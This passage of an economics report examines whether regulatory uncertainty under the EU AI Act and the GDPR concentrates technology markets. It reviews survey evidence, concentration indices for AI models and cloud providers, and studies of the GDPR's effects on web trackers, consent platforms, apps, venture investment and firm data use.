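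ACT mistakenly treats the first fraction, which is the share of firms that save anything, as the amount they save. The median amount saved in the survey is 8.9 percent. Including it lowers the estimated loss from a year's delay to about $28,000, and the total from $109,000–$375,000 to roughly $38,000–$90,000. The rest is mostly lost revenue, which ACT estimated by assuming that a firm losing clients loses 5 to 10 percent of its sales.

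Two of the survey's answers bear on concentration, one suggesting that the rules increase it and the other that they reduce it. European developers were much less likely than American ones to make AI copilots for businesses (41 versus 57 percent) and business software sold by subscription (42 versus 55 percent), but slightly more likely to make consumer apps. Most of the AI Act's high-risk uses are in business software, so this fits the idea that doubt about the rules keeps small European vendors out, but it also fits American companies' long-standing dominance of business software. Six in ten small European firms also reported delayed access to the most advanced models. If large vendors hold products back from Europe because of its rules, some European firms will use whatever is available locally instead.

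The most direct support for the argument comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, October 2025), which reports on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. Interviewees said clients were turning to large providers because they assumed these were more compliant. The forklift maker Jungheinrich praised Adobe and Microsoft and added that "among mid-sized and smaller tool vendors, we still see major deficits".

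The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned *Making digital regulation work*, and the German AI Association supported it. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) disclose in the paper that Kilian sits on the association's board and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. According to the French outlet ActuIA, the association was also among the groups behind the early start-up survey in which a third of the founders expected to be high-risk. The same lobby was therefore involved in two of the more frequently cited pieces of evidence on how the Act affects companies. Hacker and colleagues chose participants to cover a range of views, which is a sound way to discover people's concerns but doesn't reliably show how common they are.

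The paper concludes that "the AI Act itself is not the main obstacle" and that companies struggle most with the overlap between many EU laws. It also reports responses that don't help vendors. Some companies avoid high-risk systems and give up the business, and others ignore the rules because no authority is enforcing them yet.

Jungheinrich complains that it can't rely on small vendors to meet duties that everyone agrees exist, which isn't quite scope uncertainty either. Without technical standards or certificates, a buyer has no easy way to check a vendor's compliance, so it trusts a familiar name. This is a plausible reason for buying from large providers, perhaps more plausible than doubt about coverage, and it has a different remedy. A small vendor with a recognised certificate could compete on equal terms even if the boundaries of Annex III stayed as vague as they are. Collin Hogue-Spears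 of Black Duck Software, one of the experts TechRound consulted, says corporate purchasing departments already demand technical documentation and risk classifications before they sign, which would make such a certificate valuable.

### Whom do firms buy from?

Concentration differs by layer, and it is high for models. In Menlo's year-end survey, Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on models in 2025, OpenAI had 27 percent and Google had 21 percent. Those shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,770, well above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Menlo's 2023 figures were 50 percent for OpenAI, 12 percent for Anthropic and 7 percent for Google, which give an index of at least 2,693, so the index barely changed even though the leader did. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, which is a reason to be careful with the order of the three companies but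 less of a reason to doubt that they receive most of the spending.

Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of the world cloud hosting market at 29 percent in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13. The squares of these shares add up to 1,410, exactly the index that Akimitsu reports for cloud platforms, so that figure seems to leave out every smaller provider, though these would add little. National markets can be more concentrated. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. Those two shares alone would add between 1,800 and 3,200 to the index.

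In applications, by contrast, Menlo estimated that start-ups took 63 percent of business spending in 2025, up from 36 percent the year before, at the expense of established software companies. If legal doubt were driving buyers towards large providers that seem safe, the effect should show up here, because the AI Act classifies applications. The survey is American, so it can't rule out such an effect in Europe. Much of what the start-ups earn also goes to the three model companies.

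Large businesses seldom depend on one model. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37 percent used five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier. Application makers also combine models, as the coding tool Cursor does with models from several developers. Five models can come from two companies, though, and a firm with 60 staff is unlikely to behave like those surveyed. Still, a customer already using a second vendor's model can move work to it when the first vendor raises prices, so vendors have less market power at a given concentration index than if each customer had a single supplier.

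### Why the market would be concentrated anyway

Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive AI training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, if a model costs $100 million to train, one three years later would cost about $1.4 billion. Few companies can afford this, whatever the law is.

Most companies that can build leading AI models are cloud companies or have one as a partner. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They reported in January 2025 that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change clouds and could limit other firms' access to computing power. Because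 of these ties, the most convenient way for a customer to get a leading model is often through a cloud it already uses, with the charge added to its existing bill.

The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched cloud providers in a year, and blamed technical incompatibilities and the fees that providers charge for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made it more expensive to run Microsoft software on Amazon's or Google's cloud. None of these causes comes from AI rules, so clearer guidelines on high-risk systems would not remove them.

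Changing models is easier than changing clouds, but it still has costs. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse how a developer can benefit from this. In their analysis, a software company adapts a developer's AI model for its users and learns how that model behaves, where it fails and how to instruct it. When a rival's model becomes available, the company compares the cost of continuing with the cost of adapting the new one. What it has learned mainly lowers the cost of continuing.

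The developer sees this coming, and its best strategy depends on how strong the learning is:

- If experience counts for little, the developer charges a high fee, is as open as possible to encourage use, and accepts that the customer will leave.
- If experience counts for more, it keeps the fee high but withholds technical information that would also help the customer adapt the rival's model.
- If experience counts for a lot, it charges a low fee at first, since a customer with long experience will probably stay and pay later.

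Regulation plays no part in this. After two years of refining its instructions and tests for one model, the recruitment company would find it just as hard to switch if the rules were perfectly clear. We don't know how hard switching is in practice, because Xu and colleagues' model is theoretical and nobody has estimated the strength of the learning from data on real firms. They also show that switching is easier when the experience carries over to other AI models, and some of it surely does, since a well-made set of test CVs works with any of them.

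Buyers who choose on performance, as Menlo's respondents say they do, will also gather around whichever few companies make the best models.

### Forces against concentration

Open-weight models give firms an alternative to the leading laboratories, and developers use them heavily. According to Xu and colleagues, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone by August 2026. But an adaptation may be one student's experiment, and Menlo estimates that the open-weight share of business use fell from 19 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. The supply has also become less certain. Meta, long the best-known Western source of open weights, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without making the weights available.

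The AI Act may add a little to this. One legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained, which made compliance in high-risk uses extremely difficult. The Act exempts most open-source models from having to give documentation to firms that build on them. A company that builds a hiring tool on an open-weight model therefore has to meet a provider's duties with less information than a competitor that pays for a closed model. This favours closed models even where the law is clear. Hacker and colleagues want to limit the exemption to small and medium-sized developers.

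Falling prices work against concentration more reliably. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 reported that the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. If the recruitment company receives 400 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, having such a model read them all would have cost $8 at the start of that period and about 3 cents at the end. At that level, the price of the model no longer matters to the company's choice, and a start-up selling a summariser can cover its model costs from its first few customers. Low prices make it easier to enter the application market, but they do little for anyone who wants to train a rival to the best models, because they also make that investment harder to recover.

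### What would a causal test need?

To connect what firms say about the law in surveys with the market shares of the providers they pay, a researcher would have to observe firms whose legal position changed while everything else about them stayed the same.

Comparing the tasks that the Commission's guidelines settle with those they leave open comes close to that. The researcher would record, for each task, what share of new AI tools firms built themselves before and after the guidelines, and then compare the changes:

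effect of settling the question = (change in the share built for settled tasks) − (change in the share built for open tasks).

With invented numbers, suppose the share of in-house tools rises from 20 to 32 percent for scheduling interviews, which the draft exempts, and from 20 to 25 percent for summarizing candidates, which the draft may or may not cover. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves 7 points and removes influences that affect both tasks equally, such as better coding agents.

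The comparison could still mislead. The Commission probably settled the easiest cases first, and firms may never have had much doubt about those. A ruling that a tool is exempt removes both the doubt and the expected cost of compliance, so the study must also include tools that the guidelines declared high-risk. Firms can also change what they plan to build when a draft appears, well before the final version.

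The larger obstacle is the data. Eurostat's surveys ask how a firm obtained AI and what it uses AI for, but if a firm ticks both "ready-to-use" and "developed in-house", its answers don't show which kind it uses for recruiting. Few firms in the surveys would be relevant, too. The 2025 survey covered about 157,000 firms. If 20 percent used AI and 8 percent of those used it for personnel work, as in 2021, about 2,500 firms would be relevant each year. Having the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point change from a starting level of 20 percent takes about 500 firms in each of the four groups, or 2,000 in all. A 5-point change takes 8,000. Two years of surveys would supply around 5,000, which is enough to detect a large effect but could easily miss a modest one.

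No one appears to have run such a test on the AI Act, and it would have been difficult by now. The draft guidelines came out on 19 May 2026, probably after most firms had answered that year's official survey, so the 2027 survey will be the first that could show a response. Researchers could test sooner with software companies' sales records or job advertisements for AI engineers, which are available monthly. Job advertisements that disappeared without a hire would also identify firms that planned to build and then changed their minds.

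## What did the GDPR do to the market for technology vendors?

Of the markets the GDPR affected, web technology is the closest parallel to AI. A news site usually relies on outside vendors to sell its advertising and count its visitors. It adds code to its pages that connects each visitor's browser to these vendors, such as Google Analytics for measuring audiences. Many vendors store a cookie in the browser, a small file that lets them recognise it later, and the GDPR treats such identifiers as personal data.

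*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) explains how the GDPR made choosing a vendor risky. Before May 2018, the maximum fine for a privacy breach ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. It then rose to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A website could also be jointly responsible for what its vendor did with the data. For several months, it was unclear when a site outside the EU was "targeting" people inside it, and therefore whether the law covered the site.

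The GDPR is an imperfect parallel for AI rules because websites already bought these services, and few could have built an advertising exchange. The evidence can show whether nervous buyers favour large vendors, but not whether uncertainty about the rules makes firms buy what they would otherwise have built. The GDPR's larger fines and unclear rules also took effect on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate.

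### The first week

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg ran the most detailed study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Their 2022 working paper has the same main results and gives the full tables. They took the 2,000 most visited sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. After removing duplicates, they could scan 27,303 sites. An automated browser, routed through France so that sites would treat it as an EU visitor, opened each homepage and recorded every outside vendor that the page connected to. They scanned the sites on 23 and 24 May 2018, just before enforcement began on 25 May, and 13 more times by early December.

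The study compared each site with itself before the deadline. It used no control group because none seemed reliable. Foreign sites must also obey the GDPR when they target EU residents, and some sites might change their pages for all visitors. Any unrelated change after 24 May therefore counts as an effect of the law. This matters little in the first week, since about three quarters of the fall in vendor use came within days of the deadline, but it matters more each month after that.

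The average site used 14.5 vendors before the GDPR deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15 percent. The researchers defined a vendor's market share as its share of all connections between sites and vendors. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, rose from 146 to 171, or 17 percent, using those shares.

The index moved because sites did not cut every vendor in the same proportion. Google's share of all connections rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, and Facebook's rose from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Combined with the overall fall in connections, these shares imply that Google lost about 5 percent of its connections while the other vendors lost about 18 percent. Concentration fell slightly among the vendors that neither company owned.

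The concentration index of 146 treats each Google service as a separate vendor, which makes the market look almost perfectly competitive. If Google and Facebook were each counted once, the index would rise from roughly 860 before the deadline to 1,050 after it, crossing the American threshold for a moderately concentrated market.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, after 1 week | Vendors per site, after 27 weeks | Index before | Index, after 1 week | Index, after 27 weeks |
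|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Native advertising (ads styled as articles) | −14.6% | −13.2% | 4,229 | −4.8% | +10.3% |

The first four categories cover 94 percent of the connections the researchers could classify, and all four became more concentrated in the first week. Native advertising and customer-service chat became less concentrated, so a fall in vendor use doesn't always raise concentration.

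Johnson and colleagues also looked at sites that had used both the leading vendor in a category and a competitor, then dropped one. These sites kept Google's advertising platform 98.9 percent of the time, Google Analytics 93.5 percent and Facebook 87.2 percent. The leaders still lost customers. For example, the share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3 to 72.0 percent.

Concentration also rose under other ways of measuring the market, by 17.0 percent when busier sites count for more and by 22.3 percent under a different classification of vendors. But the study counts connections and has no data on prices or revenue, so it can't show whether the large vendors gained power to charge more.

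### Who chose the large vendors?

Before the GDPR, economists had predicted that privacy law would favour large firms. People might agree to share data with companies they know and refuse unfamiliar ones, so websites would list only familiar names. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of this. About 14 percent of the sites used a tool for giving cookie notices or asking for consent, and the concentration index rose by 25 points both among those sites and among the rest.

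The method supports the same conclusion. The automated browser never clicked on anything, so it recorded only the connections that sites made before a visitor could agree or refuse. Regulators consider these early connections unlawful, but they were common. Another team's survey of 1,000 popular EU sites in August 2018 found none that named its vendors on the first consent screen. Few visitors can therefore have been choosing between vendors.

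Most of the decline in vendor use came from websites dropping vendors rather than from vendors leaving Europe. A few small advertising firms announced that they would leave, but the largest vendor to disappear from sites with mostly EU visitors had been on only 101 of them, about half a percent.

It is less clear why websites kept Google. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may offer a better product or better compliance, or may draw regulators' attention away from the websites. Peukert and colleagues add that large vendors have more resources to deal with legal challenges. Neither team could test these explanations. Websites with many advertising vendors may also have dropped the small ones first because they lost little revenue by doing so, even if every vendor carried the same legal risk. Consistent with this, websites kept Google and Facebook even though neither had joined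 the advertising industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent, which made them more work for websites.

Fear of fines seems to have affected how many vendors sites dropped. Sites with a small share of EU visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors, while sites with no EU visitors dropped fewer than those with a small share. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the fine depends on global revenue. A site that earns 5 percent of its revenue in Europe risks as large a fine as a site with the same global revenue that earns all of it there, but it has much less to lose by dropping vendors.

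### How long did the effect last?

By early December 2018, the average site used as many vendors as it had before the deadline, and the overall index was within 1 percent of its starting point. The 17 percent rise had therefore disappeared within about six months. Advertising, the category European regulators watched most closely, was the main exception. Sites still used 6.3 percent fewer advertising vendors than before the deadline, and the index for that category was 6.3 percent higher.

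Vendor use may not have fully recovered by December when measured against its earlier growth. It had grown by about 6 percent in the year before the deadline. If that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December instead of 14.6, a gap of about 3 percent.

Johnson and colleagues considered several explanations for the rebound:

- Consent tools might have made sites confident enough to add vendors again. The share of sites with such a tool rose from 9.5 to 17.1 percent over the whole period, but the researchers estimate that this explains only 1.4 percent of the rebound.
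- The market was growing anyway. Growth at the earlier rate would explain about a fifth.
- Vendors that had left might have come back, but they account for only 2 percent.
- Sites may have stopped worrying, because regulators issued no major fines for this kind of tracking until December 2020. The researchers offer this as speculation, since they couldn't observe what sites expected.

Most of the rebound remains unexplained. By December, sites had re-established only about a third of the connections they had dropped, and most of the increase came from vendors they hadn't used before. That could mean that vendors had improved their services or that sites' needs had changed.

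Weak enforcement is the most interesting of these explanations because the researchers could roughly check it against two later events. In the second half of 2020, the advertising industry replaced its consent system, and websites that adopted the new version had to review their vendors. Between 10 August and 31 October, the average number of vendors fell by 7 percent and the index rose by 24 points from 162. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, then set a deadline of 1 April 2021 for complying with its cookie rules. Over the four weeks around that date, vendor use fell by 3.6 percent and the index rose by 11 points from 179.

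By mid-April 2021, the concentration index was at about 190, above its 2018 peak. The effect of the original deadline had faded by the end of 2018, but concentration rose again when websites had a new reason to review their vendors. These two comparisons also lack a control group, and vendor use was already falling in early 2020, before either event. Unclear law does not easily explain the French case, because the CNIL had published its final rules six months before the deadline.

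### A smaller estimate from a larger sample

Peukert and colleagues studied 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that records the outside domains each homepage contacts. They observed each site 21 times before the deadline and 12 times after it, so they could estimate the existing trend and look for a sudden break in it. Johnson and colleagues could not do this because they had only one scan from before the deadline.

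They found the same pattern on a much smaller scale. The concentration index rose 16 points from 951, or 1.7 percent. Google accounts for nearly all of that rise, because its market share grew 0.27 percentage points from 29.7 percent, which alone would add about 16 points. Without Google, the index was about 70 and hardly changed.

| Type of service | Google's share before | Change in percentage points |
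|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 |
| Analytics | 39.4% | +1.4 |
| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 |
| Content delivery | 70.6% | −0.4 |

Google gained market share in the two markets that depend most on personal data and lost share in two where it was already dominant. This suggests that the GDPR contributed to the change, since a general improvement in Google's products would probably have helped it in all four.

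The estimate is probably smaller mainly because the archive's computers visited every site from California, where a website that changed its pages only for Europeans would look unchanged. Three months after the deadline, Johnson and colleagues visited the same sites from the United States and France and found 1.4 more vendors per site from the United States. On sites with mostly EU visitors, the number of vendors seen from France had fallen, but the number seen from the United States had not.

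Peukert and colleagues had no control group either. They tried to rule out other events of 2018 as explanations, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. Connections to Facebook fell after the news broke in March, but fell much more after the GDPR deadline. Their concentration estimates rest on only 37 points in time, because each scan of the whole market yields one value of the index.

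Johnson and colleagues found the largest cuts in vendors at popular sites, while Peukert and colleagues found most of the change at less popular ones. Part of this apparent disagreement may arise because Johnson and colleagues counted vendors, and popular sites have more of them to drop, while Peukert and colleagues measured proportional changes.

The two studies also differ on cookies. In the first, vendors' use of cookies recovered along with everything else. In the second, the total number of outside domains soon returned to its old growth path, but the number that set cookies stayed lower. Some of the later decline may have come from Apple's and Firefox's decisions to block tracking cookies in autumn 2018.

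### What later studies change

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) challenges the idea that the effect faded. It compares publishers subject to the GDPR with a control group outside it, 294 publishers in total, from May 2017 to December 2019, using data from real people's browsers instead of an automated one. The number of trackers grew in both groups, but more slowly under the GDPR. The paper estimates that the law reduced the number of trackers by about four per publisher, or 14.8 percent.

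On this reading, vendor use returned to its old level in late 2018 because the whole market was growing, while the GDPR kept it lower than it would have been. A control group is the right way to test this, but this one is imperfect because publishers outside the EU must still follow the GDPR for their EU visitors. The law may have affected the control group too, so the true effect could be larger. The sample is also about a hundredth the size of the one in the earlier study of large websites.

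Miller and colleagues say that the GDPR disrupted tracking "without necessarily increasing market concentration", which is much weaker than saying that concentration didn't rise. They also found a limited effect on advertising trackers, whereas Johnson and colleagues had earlier found the largest and longest-lasting fall in advertising. The two teams used different lists of what counts as advertising, which may explain some of the gap, but it is less certain that the effect on advertising lasted than it seems from the earlier study alone.

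Results for mobile apps are different again. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared apps in the UK version of Google's app store. The average app contained trackers from about as many companies after the law as before, and Google and Facebook dominated throughout. Developers build trackers into the app itself, so removing one means releasing a new version. This may have made them less inclined than website owners to remove trackers quickly.

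*Clash of the Trackers* (2019) describes an early study of 1,200 popular EU sites in which little changed overall and only particular kinds of site seemed to react. A recent review, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), concludes that websites embedded fewer trackers after the GDPR took effect but that the structure of the industry stayed largely the same. It says only that the law "may have inadvertently increased market concentration", and that caution seems right. The short rise in concentration in 2018 is well established, at least for European visitors to large websites. It is not established whether the rise had a lasting effect outside advertising, and no one seems to have extended the concentration figures past June 2021.

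### The new market for consent tools

The GDPR also created a market for consent management platforms, because websites needed to ask visitors for permission. These platforms display the cookie banner and record the visitor's answer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) reports that 38.9 percent of 3,674 websites had a banner in a scan just before the May 2018 deadline, and 61.9 percent had one in a scan just after. Websites can write their own banner, install a free script or subscribe to a vendor's service, so they face something like the choice between building and buying.

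Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, traced the choices of 11,364 European websites through archived copies of their pages. The share using a consent platform that the researchers could recognise rose from 11.6 percent in 2018 to 40.3 percent in 2024. The kind of platform changed as well:

| Platform | Share of sites with a platform, 2018 | Share, 2024 |
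|---|---|---|
| Cookies Consent (free, open-source) | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Cookiebot (commercial) | 10.3% | 23.8% |
| OneTrust (commercial) | 0.8% | 20.0% |
| Google Funding Choices | not given | at most 15.9% |

The market became less concentrated between 2018 and 2024 by the usual index of market concentration, although Dimova and colleagues describe the change as consolidation, with three large providers holding about 60 percent of the market. The free script's share alone gives an index above 2,800 in 2018, while the 2024 shares give an index between about 1,250 and 1,800, depending on how the smaller platforms divide the rest. Over this period, websites moved from a free script that they installed themselves to services that companies sell.

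The leading vendors of consent tools were not large, established companies. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) counts fewer than 20 platforms before the GDPR and 30 new ones in 2020. In its European sample, Iubenda led early but soon lost its position to Cookiebot and OneTrust. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) describes a study from late 2019 in which Quantcast was the largest platform. Quantcast's banners usually asked for consent to 542 vendors with a single click, so tools of this kind do little to push websites towards a few well-known vendors.

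Dimova and colleagues interpret the move to commercial platforms as a sign that website owners care more about compliance. That is plausible, but their data can't show whether owners were unsure what the law required or just wanted someone else to do the work. They have no comparison group, since nearly every site in the sample was subject to the GDPR. Their list covers 18 platforms and probably misses smaller ones. The figure for Google includes sites that may use only its tool for visitors with ad blockers.

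Buying a consent platform didn't guarantee compliance. In 2024, 55 percent of Cookiebot banners and 49 percent of OneTrust banners had a button to reject tracking, compared with 27 percent on sites without a recognised platform. Website owners could change the vendor's default design, and many did. In May 2021 the privacy group noyb directed complaints at 500 websites that used OneTrust, not at OneTrust itself, and 42 percent of the websites had fixed their banners by August.

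## What did the GDPR do to new and small firms?

The website studies track how sites used outside vendors. They can't show whether fewer people started companies after May 2018, or whether small companies paid more to obey the law than large ones did. Either could slowly concentrate a market, because a few small firms eventually grow large. Economists have looked for these effects in app stores, venture deals, company accounts and cloud bills. The main studies don't measure the leading firms' market share, and several of the best-known numbers changed a good deal between drafts.

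### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

The largest reported effect was on phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The store held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps left each quarter until autumn 2017, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when enforcement began.

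The apps that left made up a third of the store but only about 3.3 percent of its usage, which the researchers estimated from the number of new user ratings. If all their users moved to the remaining apps in proportion to those apps' existing shares, an app with 20 percent of usage would end up with 20.7 percent, and the concentration index would rise by only about 7 percent, for example from 1,000 to 1,070.

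New apps matter more, but they were harder to count. The researchers found apps through Google's suggestions, often several quarters after launch, so an app from mid-2019 had less time to turn up than one from 2017. A simple count would have shown a decline even if there had been none. They therefore compared apps over equal periods after launch, and found that the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent after the GDPR took effect.

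After the GDPR, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7 percent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 percent. The missing apps would therefore have been nearly as successful, on average, as the ones that did appear. This suggests that developers couldn't predict which apps would succeed, because otherwise the law would have deterred only the failures. Established apps also face fewer successful newcomers each year, and the effect builds up. Janßen and colleagues estimate that this would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third. Their study counts apps, not companies, so it doesn't show whether large developers gained a larger share.

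### Did the GDPR cause the fall in apps?

The weak point of the study by Janßen and colleagues is that it has no control group. Among apps from EU developers, 42.1 percent left the store in the year after the GDPR took effect. For apps from six distant countries, including India, Japan and Russia, the share ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. The study concludes that the law affected developers everywhere, but the figures would look the same if the cause had nothing to do with Europe.

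Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed such a cause, Google's removal of outdated apps. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, and it then began removing outdated apps on a larger scale than ever before. Its store lost more than 100,000 apps on one day in late March 2018 and another half a million by the end of April. The number of apps then held steady for a month and began to fall again six days before the GDPR deadline. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank only from 2.03 to 1.96 million apps between the second and third quarters.

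The critics have the better case about the apps that left. Janßen and colleagues considered several of Google's policy changes and judged them too early or too late to matter, but they didn't discuss this purge. They note that the departing apps had received fewer updates than the rest, and they take this as a sign that developers didn't want to pay for compliance. A purge of neglected apps would produce the same pattern. The paper's best evidence is that apps that asked for sensitive data, such as contacts or location, left about twice as often as the others (29.7 against 15.6 percent within one quarter). Even this is ambiguous, since Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

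The critique is less convincing on new apps. Apple's store also went from about 200,000 new apps a quarter until mid-2017 to half as many by late 2018, and Google's purge can't explain that. Google's store was still gaining only about 60,000 new apps a quarter in 2020, according to the tracking firm AppBrain. A maturing market might explain part of the decline, and Google announced slower reviews of new apps in late 2019, so the GDPR's share is unknown.

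Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Administrative burdens made compliance difficult for 85 percent, extra costs for 48 percent and a lack of knowledge of the regulation's details for 36 percent. One developer had withdrawn several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". This is direct evidence that legal uncertainty contributed to a developer withdrawing products, but it comes from one person, who also mentioned wanting to minimise risk. The survey probably understates the damage because it missed developers who had already given up.

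### Investment in start-ups

Start-ups that can't raise money don't become competitors. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, studied venture deals, in which investors buy a share of a young company, before and after the GDPR deadline. Their first draft appeared only six months after enforcement began. *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that had opposed the law, used that draft's figures of 18 percent fewer deals and more than 50 percent less money.

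*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), the final version of the paper, compares European ventures with those in the United States and the rest of the world. It finds fewer deals and less money raised in Europe after the GDPR took effect. The trade publication AdExchanger, in *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR*, put the drop at 36 percent relative to start-ups elsewhere. This figure and the earlier 50 percent figure cover different periods and comparison groups, and the 50 percent figure is based on a few months of data.

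ITIF wrote that investment "has fallen", but the study estimates how far Europe fell behind the United States, where venture funding varies a lot from year to year. If Europe had 100 deals both before and after the deadline while the United States went from 100 to 125, the method would show a 20 percent fall in Europe, where nothing had changed. Investors who move their money across the Atlantic also distort the result. If both regions started with 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to the United States, the method would show an 18 percent fall, although Europe had lost only 10 percent. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, examines investment between the two regions.

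The effect was strongest for ventures that were newer, worked with data, or sold to consumers. The large consumer platforms therefore had fewer potential rivals some years later, but their market shares did not necessarily rise, because most start-ups fail and large companies buy many of the successful ones. A maker of hiring software only partly resembles the ventures that lost most. Like them, it depends on personal data, but it sells to businesses rather than consumers.

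### Profits, sales and firm size

If the GDPR burdened small firms most, their accounts should show it. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) examines the accounts of 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. It measures exposure to the GDPR by the share of output that each industry in each country sold to European households in 2010, before the law existed. It compares more and less exposed firms before and after 2018. The main sample excludes EU firms because shocks to the European economy unrelated to the law would also affect their results.

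Across all industries, the study found no significant effect on profits or sales. Among technology firms, profits fell by 2.1 percent for each standard deviation of exposure to the GDPR, and sales didn't change. These firms' one-off expenses rose by about a fifth and their wage bills by about a tenth, while their ordinary operating costs stayed the same. It looks as if these firms paid once for new systems and hired a few specialists. The loss of profit was no longer detectable in 2019.

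These results are much milder than the ones that first got attention:

| Result | 2022 draft | Published version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits, all industries | −8% | No significant change |
| Sales, all industries | −2% | No significant change |
| Profits, technology firms | Large firms little affected, small firms hit almost twice as hard as the average firm | −2.1% |

The draft is *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022). Tech Monitor reported another pair of figures from the same project, with profits falling 4.6 percent at large IT firms and about 12 percent at small ones.

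Frey and Presidente have thin evidence that smaller companies bore the main burden, though they still make this claim in the abstract of the published version. When they define small firms by sales, small and large firms show no difference. Small firms appear to do worse only when they define size by number of employees or total assets, and the gap is roughly two percentage points for the employee measure. The paper's database also covers large, old and productive firms far better than small ones, and Frey and Presidente ask readers to treat the result with caution. They don't claim that the link between the law and profits is necessarily causal.

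Frey told Tech Monitor that the GDPR seemed to have "led to greater market concentration", but the published figures give little support for that. Market shares are shares of sales, and Frey and Presidente find no effect on sales for small or large firms, however they define size. Lower profits could still drive some small firms out later, but the database can't be used to check this, because a firm that disappears from it may have closed or may have dropped out of its coverage.

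### What firms did with their data

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) make the most careful comparison in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. They use the records of a large cloud company to compare customers that used only European data centres with customers that used only American ones. One of the four researchers works at Microsoft, though the paper doesn't name the cloud company. The sample has about 37,000 firms in most major industries, and the two groups had followed the same trend before May 2018, which gives the study a better control group than the research on apps or websites had.

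In the February 2026 revision, European firms stored about 23 percent less data than comparable American firms two years after the GDPR took effect, and did about 14 percent less computing. (The revision reports these as 26 and 15 percent, which are differences in logarithms.) Storage may still have grown in both places, but more slowly in Europe. Computing was lower too because firms that keep less data have less to process, and they can't easily replace data with computing. If data becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to computing, firms reduce the ratio of data to computing by only 3 or 4 percent.

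Demirer and colleagues use these changes to work out how much more expensive data must have seemed to European firms. Their answer is 22 percent on average, up from 20 percent in the first version of the paper. They then follow that increase through to the cost of everything a firm produces:

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in the cost of data and computing together | Share of data and computing in the firm's spending | Rise in total production cost |
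|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.08% |

The last column is roughly the product of the two before it. For software firms, 5.3 percent of 11.8 percent is about 0.6 percent. The result is small because firms spend much more on computing than on storing data, and much more on staff and other expenses than on either.

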